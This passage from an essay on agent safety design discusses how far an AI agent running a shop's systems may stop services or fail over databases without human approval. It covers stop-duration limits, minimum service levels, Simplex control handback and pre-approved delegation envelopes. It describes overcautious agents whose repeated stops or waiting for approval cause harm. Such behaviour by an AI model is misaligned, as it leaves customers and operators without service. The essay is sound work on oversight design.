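A series of stops can do serious harm even when each one is reasonable by itself. Insulin pumps deal with this by limiting how long a stop may last. An agent could have a similar limit and a minimum level of service that it may not go below. In the shop, it would need a person's approval to take the number of working servers below six.

Returning control also matters. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a robot controller that hands control back to the complex controller once the robot is safe and stable. Other Simplex designs try to prevent unnecessary stops. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) reviews one in which the simple controller passes information to the complex one to help it avoid unsafe situations. A server has no equally clear sign of being "safe and stable", but an agent could restore service to 5% of customers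 first and stop it again if payments fail.

Requiring a minimum level of service would be a mistake if the service itself is doing the harm. For example, a shop that charges every customer twice should stop completely. People have to list such exceptions in advance, and the agent will need a person to handle any they missed.

### When the urgent act is the risky one

Suppose the shop's main database is failing and may soon corrupt the whole day's orders. The agent can switch to a copy that is 30 seconds behind. At ten orders a minute, switching would permanently lose about five orders. A simple rule that requires a person to approve every irreversible action would make the agent wait, perhaps 15 minutes at night, while the damage spread.

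The rule at the start of this section handles this case better, because it compares the switch with doing nothing. Losing five orders is far less harmful than losing a day's worth, so the agent may act. But it may also be plausible that the main database is working normally and only the agent's connection to it is broken. In that case, both databases would accept orders after the switch, and some customers might buy the same last item. If untangling the orders could cost more than a day's sales, the agent has to ask.

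Organizations can settle many of these cases before an emergency. Engineers could approve the switch in advance, provided that two separate systems confirm the failure and the copy is less than a minute behind. This is a delegation envelope for a risky act, and it relies on judgments people make when they can think carefully.

Unforeseen emergencies remain a problem. In Zabolotnii's system, an agent that needs a reviewer and cannot get one must wait or stop, which Zabolotnii acknowledges can cause harm, such as delayed medical care. In Cordon's tests, approval added only about six seconds to a 26-second task, but those were prototype runs that didn't require waking an engineer. An organization that limits its agent to safer actions therefore has to keep someone on call who can take risky ones.
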